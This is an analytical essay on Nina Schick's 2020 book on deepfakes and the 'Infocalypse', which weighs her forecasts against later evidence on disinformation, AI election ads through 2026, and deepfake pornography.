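# Nina Schick's Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse (2020) and its core argument

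## The book and what it means by the Infocalypse

*Deepfakes* is a short 2020 book by Nina Schick, a political commentator and adviser who specializes in how technology changes politics. She argues that the information most people rely on has become dangerous and untrustworthy, a condition she calls the Infocalypse, and that media made with artificial intelligence (AI) will make it worse. Monoray published the book in Britain on August 6, 2020, as *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse: What You Urgently Need to Know*. Twelve published the 224-page US edition on August 25 as *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. Translations into five languages followed, according to *Nina Schick*, a profile from the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

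The book has seven chapters. The first covers the Reddit forum where the first deepfakes appeared. The next three cover Russian disinformation, threats from inside Western democracies, and information disorder in the rest of the world. The fifth and sixth cover deepfakes already in circulation and the Covid-19 pandemic, and in the last Schick calls on like-minded people to organize.

Kirkus Reviews called the argument of *Deepfakes* "well-mounted", and Nick Cohen of The Observer likened the book to a punch in the stomach. Readers on Goodreads were more divided. Several found it rushed, and one notes that Schick admits as much in her afterword. The timing is consistent with this. Schick told a podcast from 80,000 Hours, an organization that studies which world problems most need work, that she had only just submitted the manuscript when the video of George Floyd's death appeared in May 2020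 (Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*). The book was on sale less than three months later.

In her introduction, Schick (2020) introduces the subject through her political work. In 2014 she worked at a Westminster think tank focused on the European Union and commented for broadcasters on Russia's annexation of Crimea and its invasion of eastern Ukraine. She recalls arguing with a former adviser to Boris Yeltsin who denied that Russia was at war. They could not agree on the most basic facts, so they had no basis for debate. In 2017 she worked for Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, which hackers attacked two days before the vote. A year later she advised Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who was assembling a group of political leaders, including Joe Biden, to protect elections from foreign interference. To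 get the group's attention, she and an AI company tried to clone Donald Trump's voice. They needed hours of recordings, and the result sounded only a bit like Trump.

Schick's accounts of Ukraine and the Macron campaign contain no AI forgery. The events of those years led her to see the information system as already in trouble, and when she first encountered deepfakes in 2017, she saw them as something about to enter it. The book therefore makes a claim about the recent past, which she could support with evidence in 2020, and a claim about what AI would do, which was then largely a forecast.

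### From Ovadya's threshold to Schick's condition

Schick took the word "Infocalypse" from Aviv Ovadya, an American technologist who used it as the title of a talk to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area a few weeks before the 2016 US election. Warzel (2018) reported in the BuzzFeed News article *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* that Ovadya criticized the incentives of Facebook, Twitter and Google. They favored clicks, shares and advertising money over the quality of information, which rewarded misleading or polarizing material. Ovadya feared that this was building toward "a kind of critical threshold of addictive and toxic misinformation". Employees of the big platforms largely ignored the talk.

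Schick credits Ovadya with coining the term, but he coined only its present sense. Timothy C. May, a writer on cryptography, used the phrase "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse" in 1988 to mock officials who invoked terrorists and child pornographers whenever they wanted to restrict encryption.

In a later essay, *What's worse than fake news?*, Ovadya asked which would hurt civilization more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". There he spelled the word "infopocalypse" and explained it as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas". He wrote that societies were heading for this failure but could avert it with enough investment.

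Schick reads Ovadya as asking whether there is a limit beyond which a society can no longer cope with the mass of bad information. She notes that he never settled on a single definition of the Infocalypse, and she defines it as the "increasingly dangerous and no longer trustworthy information ecosystem" in which most people now live (translated from the German edition). By information ecosystem she means all the channels, platforms, producers and audiences through which people get information and pass it on. She describes the Infocalypse as a developing state that draws in more and more people, rather than a single event.

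This change matters because a society could in principle find out whether it had crossed a defined threshold, but a condition that surrounds everyone and deepens gradually is much harder to test for. Schick concedes that it is difficult to say when the Infocalypse began or how far it has spread. The word "Coming" in the American subtitle fits Ovadya's meaning better than hers. She was also not the first to say that the disaster had already begun. BuzzFeed's *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing* (2020) appeared in May, three months before her book.

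### The argument

Schick's reasoning starts from the pace of change. She argues that societies had time to adapt during the roughly four centuries between the printing press and photography. The internet, the smartphone and social media then transformed the way people communicate within three decades, and she expected about 5.3 billion people, two-thirds of humanity, to be connected by 2023. Her comparison omits the telegraph, film, radio and television, which all arrived between photography and the internet, so fast change in media is older than she allows. Her argument can still hold if laws and habits lag behind the technology now, whether or not they also lagged in that earlier period.

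The lag leaves room for abuse by both governments and lone influencers. Schick distinguishes disinformation, which people spread in order to deceive, from misinformation, which is also false but spread without that intent. Much of both consists of cheapfakes, which are media made misleading without AI, through crude editing, a wrong label or a false context. Many of her examples come from Russian operations. The gravest example she gave Wiblin and Harris was Myanmar, where people used cheapfakes on Facebook to incite genocide.

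Video matters especially to Schick's argument because she thinks people trust it most. She cites "processing fluency", a cognitive bias that leads people to accept as true whatever looks or sounds right. In one experiment she mentioned, people were more willing to believe a written statement that macadamia nuts are related to coconuts when it came with a picture of the two. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed her, asked whether a forged video was two or three times as persuasive as a written lie. Schick did not estimate the difference, but said that 67% of people go to video first for information. That is a reason to care about video, but it does not measure how much more convincing video is. Wiblin's own example was that people readily believe an invented quotation beside a photograph of Einstein. This shows that people ask for little proof, but also that a forger gains little from better proof.

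AI then makes forgery cheaper and easier. Schick wrote in 2020 that within a few years anyone with a smartphone would be able to produce Hollywood-quality effects with little skill and for almost nothing. A year later she predicted that YouTubers would be able to do this by the end of the decade. Voice cloning advanced faster. By 2021, three years after the unconvincing Trump recording, companies were advertising voice clones made from five seconds of audio.

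Schick derives two harms from these premises. Some people will believe forgeries, and others will stop believing anything, even genuine recordings. She fears the second outcome more. She thinks education can partly counter deception, since young people who grow up with filters and virtual influencers already recognize manipulated media, though she worries more about people who are only now coming online. She calls cynicism an existential risk to liberal democracy, because citizens who share no facts have no basis for debate. Cynicism also helps the guilty, who can dismiss a real recording as fake. A person who grows more cynical is harder to deceive, but a population can suffer both harms at once, and Schick describes a "spectrum of gullibility" that runs from total belief to total disbelief.

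Wiblin took a more reassuring view. Before about 1900 nobody could prove an event with a recording, and people relied on sources they had reason to trust. He suggested that the twentieth century may have been an exception, because engineers had learned to record sound and moving pictures but not yet to synthesize them. Schick answered that the earlier world was not one to return to, and that too much information can leave people as helpless as too little, which she called "censorship through noise". They disagree about whether trusted institutions can establish what happened the way recordings used to. Her evidence that they cannot is mostly the polarization she had watched in European and American politics, which had many causes besides false information.

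### How the forging works

Schick dates the technical breakthrough to 2014, when Ian Goodfellow, then a graduate student, proposed the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It sets two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image resembling a photograph of a face. The discriminator receives a mix of real photographs and the generator's images and assigns each a probability of being real. The discriminator then adjusts to separate the two better, and the generator adjusts so that its fakes score higher. In theory, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of one half. *Facing reality?* (2022), a report by the EU police agency Europol, gives a practical example. Faces in early deepfake videos did not blink, because people in the training pictures seldom had their eyes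 shut. Once developers added footage of blinking, the flaw disappeared, and investigators lost an easy way to spot fakes.

Most image and video generators are now diffusion models rather than GANs. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from a picture in small steps, so they can start with pure noise and produce a new picture that matches a written request. Transformers, networks that learn how the parts of a sequence relate to one another, write nearly all synthetic text and form the core of many video generators. Schick's forecast of cheap forgery did not depend on GANs, and the newer designs have, if anything, strengthened it, since a user can now type a sentence where the maker of a face swap in 2018 had to gather footage and train a network on it.

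### What counts as a deepfake

Schick uses "synthetic media" for images, audio, video or text that AI has altered or wholly generated. Her definition of "deepfake" differs between editions. In the English edition, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, she reserves the word for synthetic media that is used "maliciously as disinformation" or that circulates as misinformation. In the German edition, she first applies it to all synthetic media, then discusses malicious and accidental uses, and concludes that people generally call all artificially generated media deepfakes. She presents this as her own definition and says the field has not agreed on one.

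Farid's technical review, *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, also uses the wider sense, applying the term to any text, image, audio or video that a machine-learning system has synthesized. The narrower sense works better for Schick's argument. Under the wide one, a company's training video with a synthetic presenter is a deepfake, and a rising number of deepfakes doesn't show how many people have been fooled. But the narrow sense is awkward for the book's opening example, a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, which Schick calls a deepfake. Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed made it as a public warning, and the synthetic Obama later tells viewers to be careful about what they trust online. Nobody who watches to the end is deceived, so under the narrow sense the video becomes a deepfake only when someone cuts it short or passes it off as real.

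### One name for many problems

The book's main term, "Infocalypse", is similarly loose. In a 2021 Goodreads review, Pavol Hardos found Schick informative on deepfakes but vague on the information ecosystem, and objected that she lumps several distinct problems into a catchphrase. The term covers state propaganda, honest mistakes, hostile arguments over abortion and Brexit, face-swapped pornography, fraud and fake coronavirus products. These have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a law against sexual deepfakes gives victims grounds to go to the police, but it doesn't change how a state broadcaster reports a war.

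Schick answered part of this when she spoke to Wiblin and Harris. She treated deepfakes and older falsehoods as one issue, because she saw a deepfake as only a more sophisticated form of visual disinformation entering a system that is already corroding. This is persuasive for political forgery, since the same people spread both kinds through the same channels. It is less persuasive for pornography, where a woman can be humiliated even if every viewer knows that the video is fake. Asked why deepfakes had not yet caused the political chaos that many had predicted, Schick said that existing methods were already devastatingly effective and that a really good fake video was still hard to make. By this account, AI had added little to political deception by 2021, and most of the damage she describes had other causes.

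Wiblin also pointed out that nobody has a good measure of how misinformed people are, or can say whether they are more misinformed than 10, 50 or 200 years ago, so anyone can claim that things have become better or worse. Schick agreed that this was very hard to answer, but she said the more important point was that people had never before faced so much bad information, in such sophisticated forms and so easy to spread.

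In her reply, Schick changes the subject from what people believe to what reaches them. Bad information can increase without making people more misinformed, if good information also increases or if most of the bad goes unread. Schick had called the problem just as important as climate change, but climate scientists have a long temperature record and she has no equivalent. Ovadya saw the need for one, and the first remedy in his essay is a system for monitoring the information ecosystem, to show how it is changing and whether it is getting better. He had made a start in 2016, when he used an off-the-shelf analytics tool and found that a significant proportion of the most popular news on online platforms was inaccurate or misleading.

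### The 90 percent forecast

One of Schick's claims does include a number. In the 2021 interview she said that some experts she had spoken to expected up to 90% of online audiovisual content to be synthetic by the end of the decade. She called it "a really punchy stat" and did not name the experts, but thought the trend was clear. In January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, she told Yahoo Finance that "we might reach 90 percent of online content generated by AI by 2025", as PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) reported. She had kept the 90% figure but now applied it to all online content, set the date about five years earlier, and gave the forecast as her own.

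Between those two statements, the figure gained official backing when Europol wrote in 2022 that experts estimate as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". The footnote cites only Schick's book, so Europol and Schick are not independent sources for the figure. The date is also uncertain, since a speaker biography, Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives her prediction in the book as more than 90% by 2030.

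Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video, made a similar forecast. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalled predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He allowed that the present share is hard to measure and now expects the web to get close to 95% in the coming years. Schick advises Synthesia, according to SAG-AFTRA, and she praised its product in the same answer in which she gave the 90% figure. Synthesia has an interest in people expecting a lot of synthetic video, though this does not make the forecasts wrong.

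Measurements now exist for text, and they are well below 90%. Graphite, a firm that helps websites rank in search engines, analyzed 65,000 web addresses posted between 2020 and 2025. AI-generated articles multiplied after the launch of ChatGPT and briefly outnumbered new articles by people, but by October 2025 the two were roughly equal, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Dolezal and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used the Internet Archive and found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. The Pew Research Center describes its own findings as broadly in line with such studies, but cautions that it could date only 10% to 15% of the pages in a given sample and that these are not a random selection of the web. Graphite counted articles while Dolezal and colleagues counted websites,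 so their figures need not match. By either figure, the 2025 forecast was wrong about text, though a rise from almost nothing to a third or a half within three years is still very fast.

These counts do not test the forecast Schick passed on in 2021, which was about audiovisual media and runs to the end of the decade. Pew, for instance, analyzed only the body text of each page. Even a 90% share would not establish that the Infocalypse had arrived. Europol itself notes that most synthetic media is made for games or to improve services or quality of life, and a million synthetic product videos that deceive no one would still raise the percentage.

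## Political disinformation from Russia and within the United States

Schick begins her case that bad information does serious political harm with Russia, whose methods she had watched since 2014. In most of her Russian examples, people working for the Russian state take a real event or division and add falsehoods to it until the two sides can no longer agree on the facts. She usually has good evidence that an operation took place, but evidence that it changed what people believed or how they voted is much harder to find.

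### The Russian cases

In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Schick writes that pro-Russian separatists had mistaken it for a Ukrainian military plane, and that investigators traced the launcher's journey from Russia and back. Moscow denied any involvement. The state broadcaster Russia Today, whose editor spoke of waging an information war against the whole West, streamed Moscow's version free on YouTube. Schick uses the case to show that a government can keep an established fact in dispute by contradicting it everywhere at once. In its review of her book, the website Reaction agrees that this tactic worked and recalls that respectable Western analysts debated for years whether Russia was right. Dutch judges nevertheless convicted three men in their absence in 2022 of murdering the people on board.

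In the "Lisa" case, Russian state television reported that refugees in Germany had raped a 13-year-old girl. The rape had never happened, but the story spread on social media, and demonstrators gathered outside the chancellery in Berlin and accused the government of a cover-up. Schick thinks such stories were powerful because they drew on real and often justified fears and seemed to confirm them.

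Her main example in the United States is the Internet Research Agency, an organization in St. Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. She described its method to Wiblin and Harris. Over several years, the staff built communities for groups with opposing politics, such as gun owners, Texan secessionists and Black Americans. They first attracted real Americans with memes and slogans that encouraged pride in the group's identity. As the 2016 election approached, they added political grievances, many of them legitimate. They told Black users, for example, that neither Hillary Clinton nor Donald Trump cared about them, so they should stay at home. The book reproduces a page called "Black Matters" with 223,799 likes, and a post from "Army of Jesus" in which Satan says that if he wins, Clinton wins. The agency also ran pages both for and against the Black Lives Matter movement to make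 each side angrier about what it already believed.

Operation Double Deceit used the same approach from Ghana. In 2020, people there ran social media accounts about racism and police violence in the United States on behalf of people in Russia. CNN, the network-analysis firm Graphika, Facebook and Twitter worked together to expose the operation. Schick is encouraged by that cooperation, but the case also shows how easily a state can outsource such work abroad.

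Schick then draws a conclusion that the cases do not support. She takes Americans' split along party lines over Russian interference as a sign that "the Kremlin's strategy is working beautifully". But the dispute was about whether a sitting president had won fairly. Democrats and Republicans had strong reasons of their own to disagree about that, and probably would have even if the operation had changed no votes.

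### The disputed account of the migration crisis

Schick makes her most ambitious causal claim about the arrival of refugees in Europe in 2015 and 2016. She writes that Russia set off the crisis by bombing civilians in Syria, then used disinformation about it to damage Europe. She cites NATO's view that Moscow was using migration as a weapon. She also argues that concern about immigration, heightened by the crisis, decided the Brexit referendum.

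The "Lisa" case supports the claim that Russian media exploited the refugee crisis. The claim that Russia started the crisis is contested, and the timing is evidence against it. Russia began its air strikes on September 30, 2015, more than four years into the Syrian war and after the summer in which, by Schick's own account, more than a million refugees reached Germany. Moscow had backed the Syrian government from the start, and its bombing may well have driven out people who came later, but the strikes could not have caused a movement already under way. It is also unclear whether Moscow wanted to send refugees to Europe or mainly wanted its ally to win. In either case, bombing is not disinformation, so it is weak evidence about the information ecosystem.

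### What Russian accounts changed in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) conducted the best direct test of the Internet Research Agency's influence, published as *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016, in October and again after the election, and linked the answers to the posts that had appeared in each person's feed. They could then compare changes in attitudes with how much Russian material each person could have seen.

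Eady and colleagues estimated that at least 32 million American users could have seen the Russian campaign's posts in the eight months before the vote. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents had, so the posts mostly reached people who already favored Trump. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

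This is strong evidence against a large effect on Twitter, but it does not rule out a small one. Schick put Trump's winning margin at 70,000 votes, out of about 137 million cast. An operation that changed 70,000 votes would, on average, have changed less than one vote among 1,496 respondents. The study also did not cover Facebook, which about 3.5 times as many Americans used and where the agency had built many of its communities. Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* cautions that Russia's efforts may have had other kinds of effects.

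Schick is more careful on this point than her publishers' advertising suggests. She told Wiblin that nobody can quantify the agency's effect on Black turnout, and that it is intellectually lazy to say Trump won only because of the Russians. Her broader claim that older forms of disinformation were "devastatingly effective" in politics needs more evidence than she gives.

Wiblin thought the most influential Russian act of 2016 was the theft and gradual release of Democratic Party emails. Those emails were mostly genuine, so they fit awkwardly into a theory about false information. Schick believed the American media had learned from this by 2020, and cited their caution over Hunter Biden's laptop as an example of how to treat an unverified leak. Prosecutors used that laptop as evidence at his 2024 trial. Suspicion of foreign disinformation can protect the public from forgeries, but it can also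 delay the spread of true information.

### Disinformation from within

In the chapter on the West, Schick argued that Americans and Europeans are damaging their own societies. Foreign governments may have helped Trump into office, but much of the false information came from the president's own Twitter account. She warned that the United States might be approaching a "tipping point", after which its democratic system could no longer cope with disinformation. She expected the 2020 election to test this, and discussed the prospect of violence around it with the podcaster Sam Harris in *The Information Apocalypse* (Harris, 2020), an episode published less than three weeks before the vote.

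This was her most accurate political forecast. Schick told Wiblin that in her book she had expected the domestic information war to matter more than the foreign one. Throughout 2020, Trump claimed that the election would be stolen through postal ballot fraud, and on January 6, 2021, supporters who believed this stormed the Capitol. These events depended little on forgery, because a president who repeats a false claim for months will reach almost everyone without a fake video.

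It is harder to say whether the country passed a tipping point, because Schick gives no way to recognize one. A partial check is possible because she was sure that if a Republican won the next election, Democratic voters would also believe it had been stolen. Trump won in 2024, and Kamala Harris conceded the next day. Some Democrats may have had doubts, but their leaders did not campaign to overturn the result. What party leaders say seems to matter at least as much as the general state of the information ecosystem.

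Schick also covers disinformation outside the West. Myanmar's government loosened its control of the internet in 2014, and Facebook soon became almost the only part of it that people used. Schick blames ultranationalist monks and other local groups, rather than the state, for the falsehoods about the Rohingya minority, although Facebook also removed pages in 2018 that the country's military had secretly run. She gives examples of both censorship and fabrication from the Covid-19 pandemic. The Chinese authorities made a Wuhan doctor who had warned of the virus sign a statement that he had spread false information, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, later shared an article claiming that the virus came from America. According to Reaction, these lies arguably backfired on Beijing but added to confusion that set back public health in the West. Schick also includes some 34,000 fake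 coronavirus products found by Interpol, though these are more a matter of ordinary fraud than of politics.

### Cheapfakes in 2020

None of these cases needed AI, but the publishers sold the book partly on what AI would do to elections. The British description warned that people could use deepfakes to "swing Presidential elections", and the American one that deepfakes threatened to take voter manipulation to "unprecedented new heights". The first test was the 2020 US election, held within three months of the book's publication. In *Don't Underestimate the Cheapfake*, an article she first wrote for MIT Technology Review soon after that election, Schick (2023) says that deepfakes did not disrupt the vote as many had predicted, while cheapfakes "had a banner year".

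Schick's leading example, which was unrelated to the election, is a picture Zhao Lijian tweeted on November 30, 2020. It showed a grinning Australian soldier holding a bloody knife to an Afghan boy's throat. An Australian inquiry had just found credible information linking 25 soldiers to the murders of 39 Afghan civilians and prisoners. The picture was fake, and Schick thought a beginner with Photoshop could have made it. It still caused a major diplomatic incident, in which Australia's prime minister demanded an apology and Beijing refused.

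Wiblin inferred from this that technical quality may matter less than Schick's argument requires. The picture was powerful because it referred to killings that Australia had investigated and because a senior official had posted it. He wondered whether Zhao had meant anyone to take it for a photograph, but Schick insisted that the Chinese had presented it as real. Since she treats cheapfakes and deepfakes as one problem, she expected better forgeries to make it worse. That does not follow from the Zhao case, because a crude picture was enough to cause a diplomatic crisis and a perfect one might have done no more.

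### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

By 2024, the tools were far better and many countries were holding elections. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections. They sorted the cases by whether the maker meant to deceive, and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

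Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice. Each of the 39 deceptive items could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. An impersonator could have recorded the best-known one, a phone message in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, also found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content.

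Kapoor and Narayanan explain this through demand. People look for information that fits what they already believe and are less critical of it, so a crude fake is good enough for them, while opponents will reject even a good one. Making more fakes therefore adds little, because they all compete for the attention of the same partisans. Eady and colleagues observed something similar on Twitter in 2016.

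One limit of the analysis is that Kapoor and Narayanan judged intent and cost themselves, having predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. A few hundred dollars per video also becomes expensive when a campaign wants a thousand versions aimed at different voters. The database is small, too. Researchers who kept a similar database write in Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that most such collections have fewer than 100 examples and do not represent what circulates online. None of these collections could capture a voice message shared privately.

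The Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results of the 2024 British, French, European or US elections, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. But NPR (2024) quoted an observer who saw a "general polluting of the information ecosystem where people just started to give up". This wider damage is Schick's greater fear, and counting election deepfakes cannot show whether it has happened. However, *Don't Panic Yet*, another Knight Institute publication, argues that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

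One of NPR's examples is a use of synthetic media that Schick's concern with deception doesn't cover. In Indonesia, the party Golkar published a video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. The video appealed to voters' feelings about Suharto and didn't need to convince anyone that he was alive.

### The 2026 midterms

Schick said in 2021 that only technical limits, not ethical concerns, were holding political deepfakes back. Most of those limits had gone by the US midterm elections of November 2026, so the midterms are a better test of her forecast than the 2020 or 2024 elections.

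By mid-October, campaigns and their allies had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). Most came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. The images included defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card (Solender, 2026, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*). In 2020, a campaign would have needed actors and a film crew for such scenes.

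The results give little sign that the advertisements worked. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought their campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico might have won by more without the advertisements, but his victory is hard to reconcile with the idea that deepfakes can readily swing elections.

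One reason may be that many of these ads were never meant to persuade opponents. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests, admittedly as speculation, that they exist mainly to spread among influencers who already support the candidate, which can bring in money and followers. AI may also put some voters off. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that distrust of AI was the one thing left and right seemed to share. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor warned in the same article that an ad can leave an emotional impression even on viewers who know it is synthetic. If so, labeling AI content would solve only part of the problem.

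Legal and reputational risks, as well as technical limits, had restrained political deepfakes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study based on the accounts of influencers, political consultants and other creators, found that they made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to reduce these risks. Some restraint has remained among people who work under their own names, although Schick had expected it to disappear once the tools improved.

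Foreign operatives have less reputation to lose, and they have found AI most useful for writing. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Schick's book had included an earlier example, a Twitter profile for "Maisy Kinsley", a Bloomberg journalist who did not exist. Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University reported in 2025 that a propaganda site with Russian ties published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted generative AI, and that readers found them about as persuasive as before. The increased output supports Schick's argument about cost, but the study did not show that the site changed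 anyone's vote.

Chatbots give voters only partial help against such material. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves.

### Whether video persuades more than text

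Foreign operatives gained a lot from written articles, which is a problem for Schick's emphasis on video. She told Wiblin that audiovisual media is the most important form of communication, partly because many people coming online in the next decade may read less well. The macadamia-nut experiment she cited did not involve video or politics.

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues made the more relevant comparison, between video and text, in two 2021 survey experiments with 7,609 Americans. They randomly assigned people to watch one of 72 persuasive clips, read a detailed transcript of one, or see neither. People who watched were more likely to believe that the event had happened. But video was only slightly better than text at changing attitudes or intended behavior. The difference between watching and reading was no larger than the difference between reading and seeing nothing.

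Schick is therefore right that people see video as better evidence, but probably wrong if she means that it changes their politics much more. The clips in the experiments were not deepfakes, and people saw them in a survey rather than from a friend or a favorite influencer, so a forged scandal could work differently. Video's advantage should matter most when the event itself would ruin someone, such as a politician taking a bribe, and least when a campaign is meant to make people angrier about something they already believe.

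## Deepfake pornography and fraud

Deepfakes began as pornography. On November 2, 2017, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name. He posted videos that put famous actresses' faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers, which he made using free tools that AI researchers had published. Samantha Cole, a journalist at VICE's technology site Motherboard, tracked him down and in December published the first in-depth article about the videos. Schick retells the story in her book. According to Blinkist's *Deepfakes and the Infocalypse summary*, she gives the example of Scarlett Johansson, who could not protect her name from such videos despite being the highest-paid actress in Hollywood.

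The forum's founder also shared his code. In VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, Cole recalled that by mid-January 2018 other users had built it into FakeApp, a program that was much easier to use. The first videos showed celebrities such as Jessica Alba, but VICE reported that some users were soon posting videos of their high school girlfriends and other private citizens.

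Reddit closed the forum on February 7, 2018. This did little to stop the videos, because the code was already on GitHub, a site where programmers share and improve software. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) found in *The State of Deepfakes* that about 20,000 GitHub users had starred one face-swapping project by mid-2019. In *How You Can End Up in a Porn Without Even Knowing It*, an essay for the book's release, Schick writes that Reddit acted quickly but that "the nuclear code had been released". However, Reddit closed the forum three months after it opened and about two months after Cole's article. Closing it earlier might have slowed the spread, but only before the code was public.

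The same thing happened in June 2019 with DeepNude, a $50 app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Another article by Cole brought so many visitors that the app's servers failed, and its makers withdrew it within days of launch. They sold it the next month for $30,000, and others copied and redistributed the software.

### What the 96% figure counted

Writers on deepfakes often say that 96% of them are pornographic. The figure comes from Ajder and colleagues, who worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sells deepfake detection. In June and July 2019 they found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography, 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, and about 600 were on YouTube and similar services. The company's count in December 2018 produced the same percentage, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First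 Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Every pornographic video showed a woman. On the five largest sites the researchers analyzed, 99% of the women were entertainers, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers.

The count left out still images and audio, and all its sources were in English. It also favored videos openly presented as deepfakes, because the researchers looked at YouTube channels that mainly published deepfakes and searched most other general sites for the word "deepfake". Someone who wants to pass off a forged speech as real will not label it that way, so the method would have missed most political deception. Such forgeries were probably rare in 2019, and pornography would very likely have dominated any wider count. But the figure covers only deepfake videos that were easy to find.

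A newer figure for the pornographic share, 98%, comes from a 2023 survey by the technology blog Security Hero. UN Women's *AI-powered online abuse* repeats it and adds that 99% of the people targeted are women, although the same page puts the pornographic share at 90% to 95%. The page also says there were 550% more deepfake videos in 2023 than in 2019, which implies about 95,000. Schick passed on a much higher forecast from experts, who told her in 2020 that there were already more than 40,000 pornographic deepfakes and that the number was doubling every six months and would reach 720,000 by 2022. If the counts are comparable, the forecast was more than seven times too high.

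Counting videos has since become a poor way to measure the problem, because the easiest tools produce still images. Surveys of victims would be more useful. New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* cites a 2019 survey in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in which 14.1% of respondents said someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. The sample was not representative, and the question also covered images made without AI. The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* identified more than 35,000 instances depicting 26 members of the US Congress, most of them women.

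### Schick's case that this is a weapon

Schick argues that deepfake pornography, which in 2018 could be dismissed as a nuisance for film stars, now makes every woman a potential target, and that attackers use it to humiliate and silence women. She also calls the abuse a "harbinger" of a broader civil rights problem, because the same software can copy anyone's face or voice. Some activists who work on deepfake pornography have told her that talk of politics and commercial uses distracts from the women whom deepfakes already hurt. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she replied that these are all parts of one spectrum. Her argument may win over readers who would otherwise ignore the subject, but it treats the abuse as important partly because it warns of what could happen to other people.

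The best-known case is that of Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in Mumbai who had criticized India's ruling party, the BJP. In 2018 a contact sent her a pornographic video with her face in it. She told The World (2019) that she froze after a few frames and later vomited, had palpitations for two days and went to the hospital. She said one party leader's post of the video was shared about 200,000 times, and that the video reached her father's and brother's phones. According to Schick, whoever was behind the video also published her phone number, and strangers messaged her to ask her price for sex. When Ayyub went to the police in New Delhi, they refused to file a complaint.

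Wiblin told Schick that a BJP activist had made the video and that it had driven the woman out of public life. Ayyub's own account differs on both points. She said she did not know who made it, only that people from the ruling party had circulated it. She had withstood years of other attacks, but said that "this video broke me". She stayed off Twitter and Facebook for two to three months, then returned to critical journalism, though she was more careful and still afraid.

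Such attacks have continued in India with cheaper tools. Al Jazeera reported on a study of AI-generated images of Muslim women there, including fabricated pornography of journalists and activists. The sexualized images drew more than 6.7 million interactions, more than any other kind in the study.

The Telegram bot that Schick described to Wiblin shows how the abuse spread to women who were not public figures. A user sent the bot a photograph of a clothed woman and received a fake nude. The bot ran a version of the DeepNude software on its own servers, so users needed only a smartphone. It was free, although users could pay about $1.50 to skip the queue and remove watermarks. Unlike the forum videos of 2017, which had needed many pictures of a person, the bot needed only one. Giorgio Patrini told BuzzFeed News in *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea A Telegram Network Is Sharing Fake* that a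 Facebook profile picture would do.

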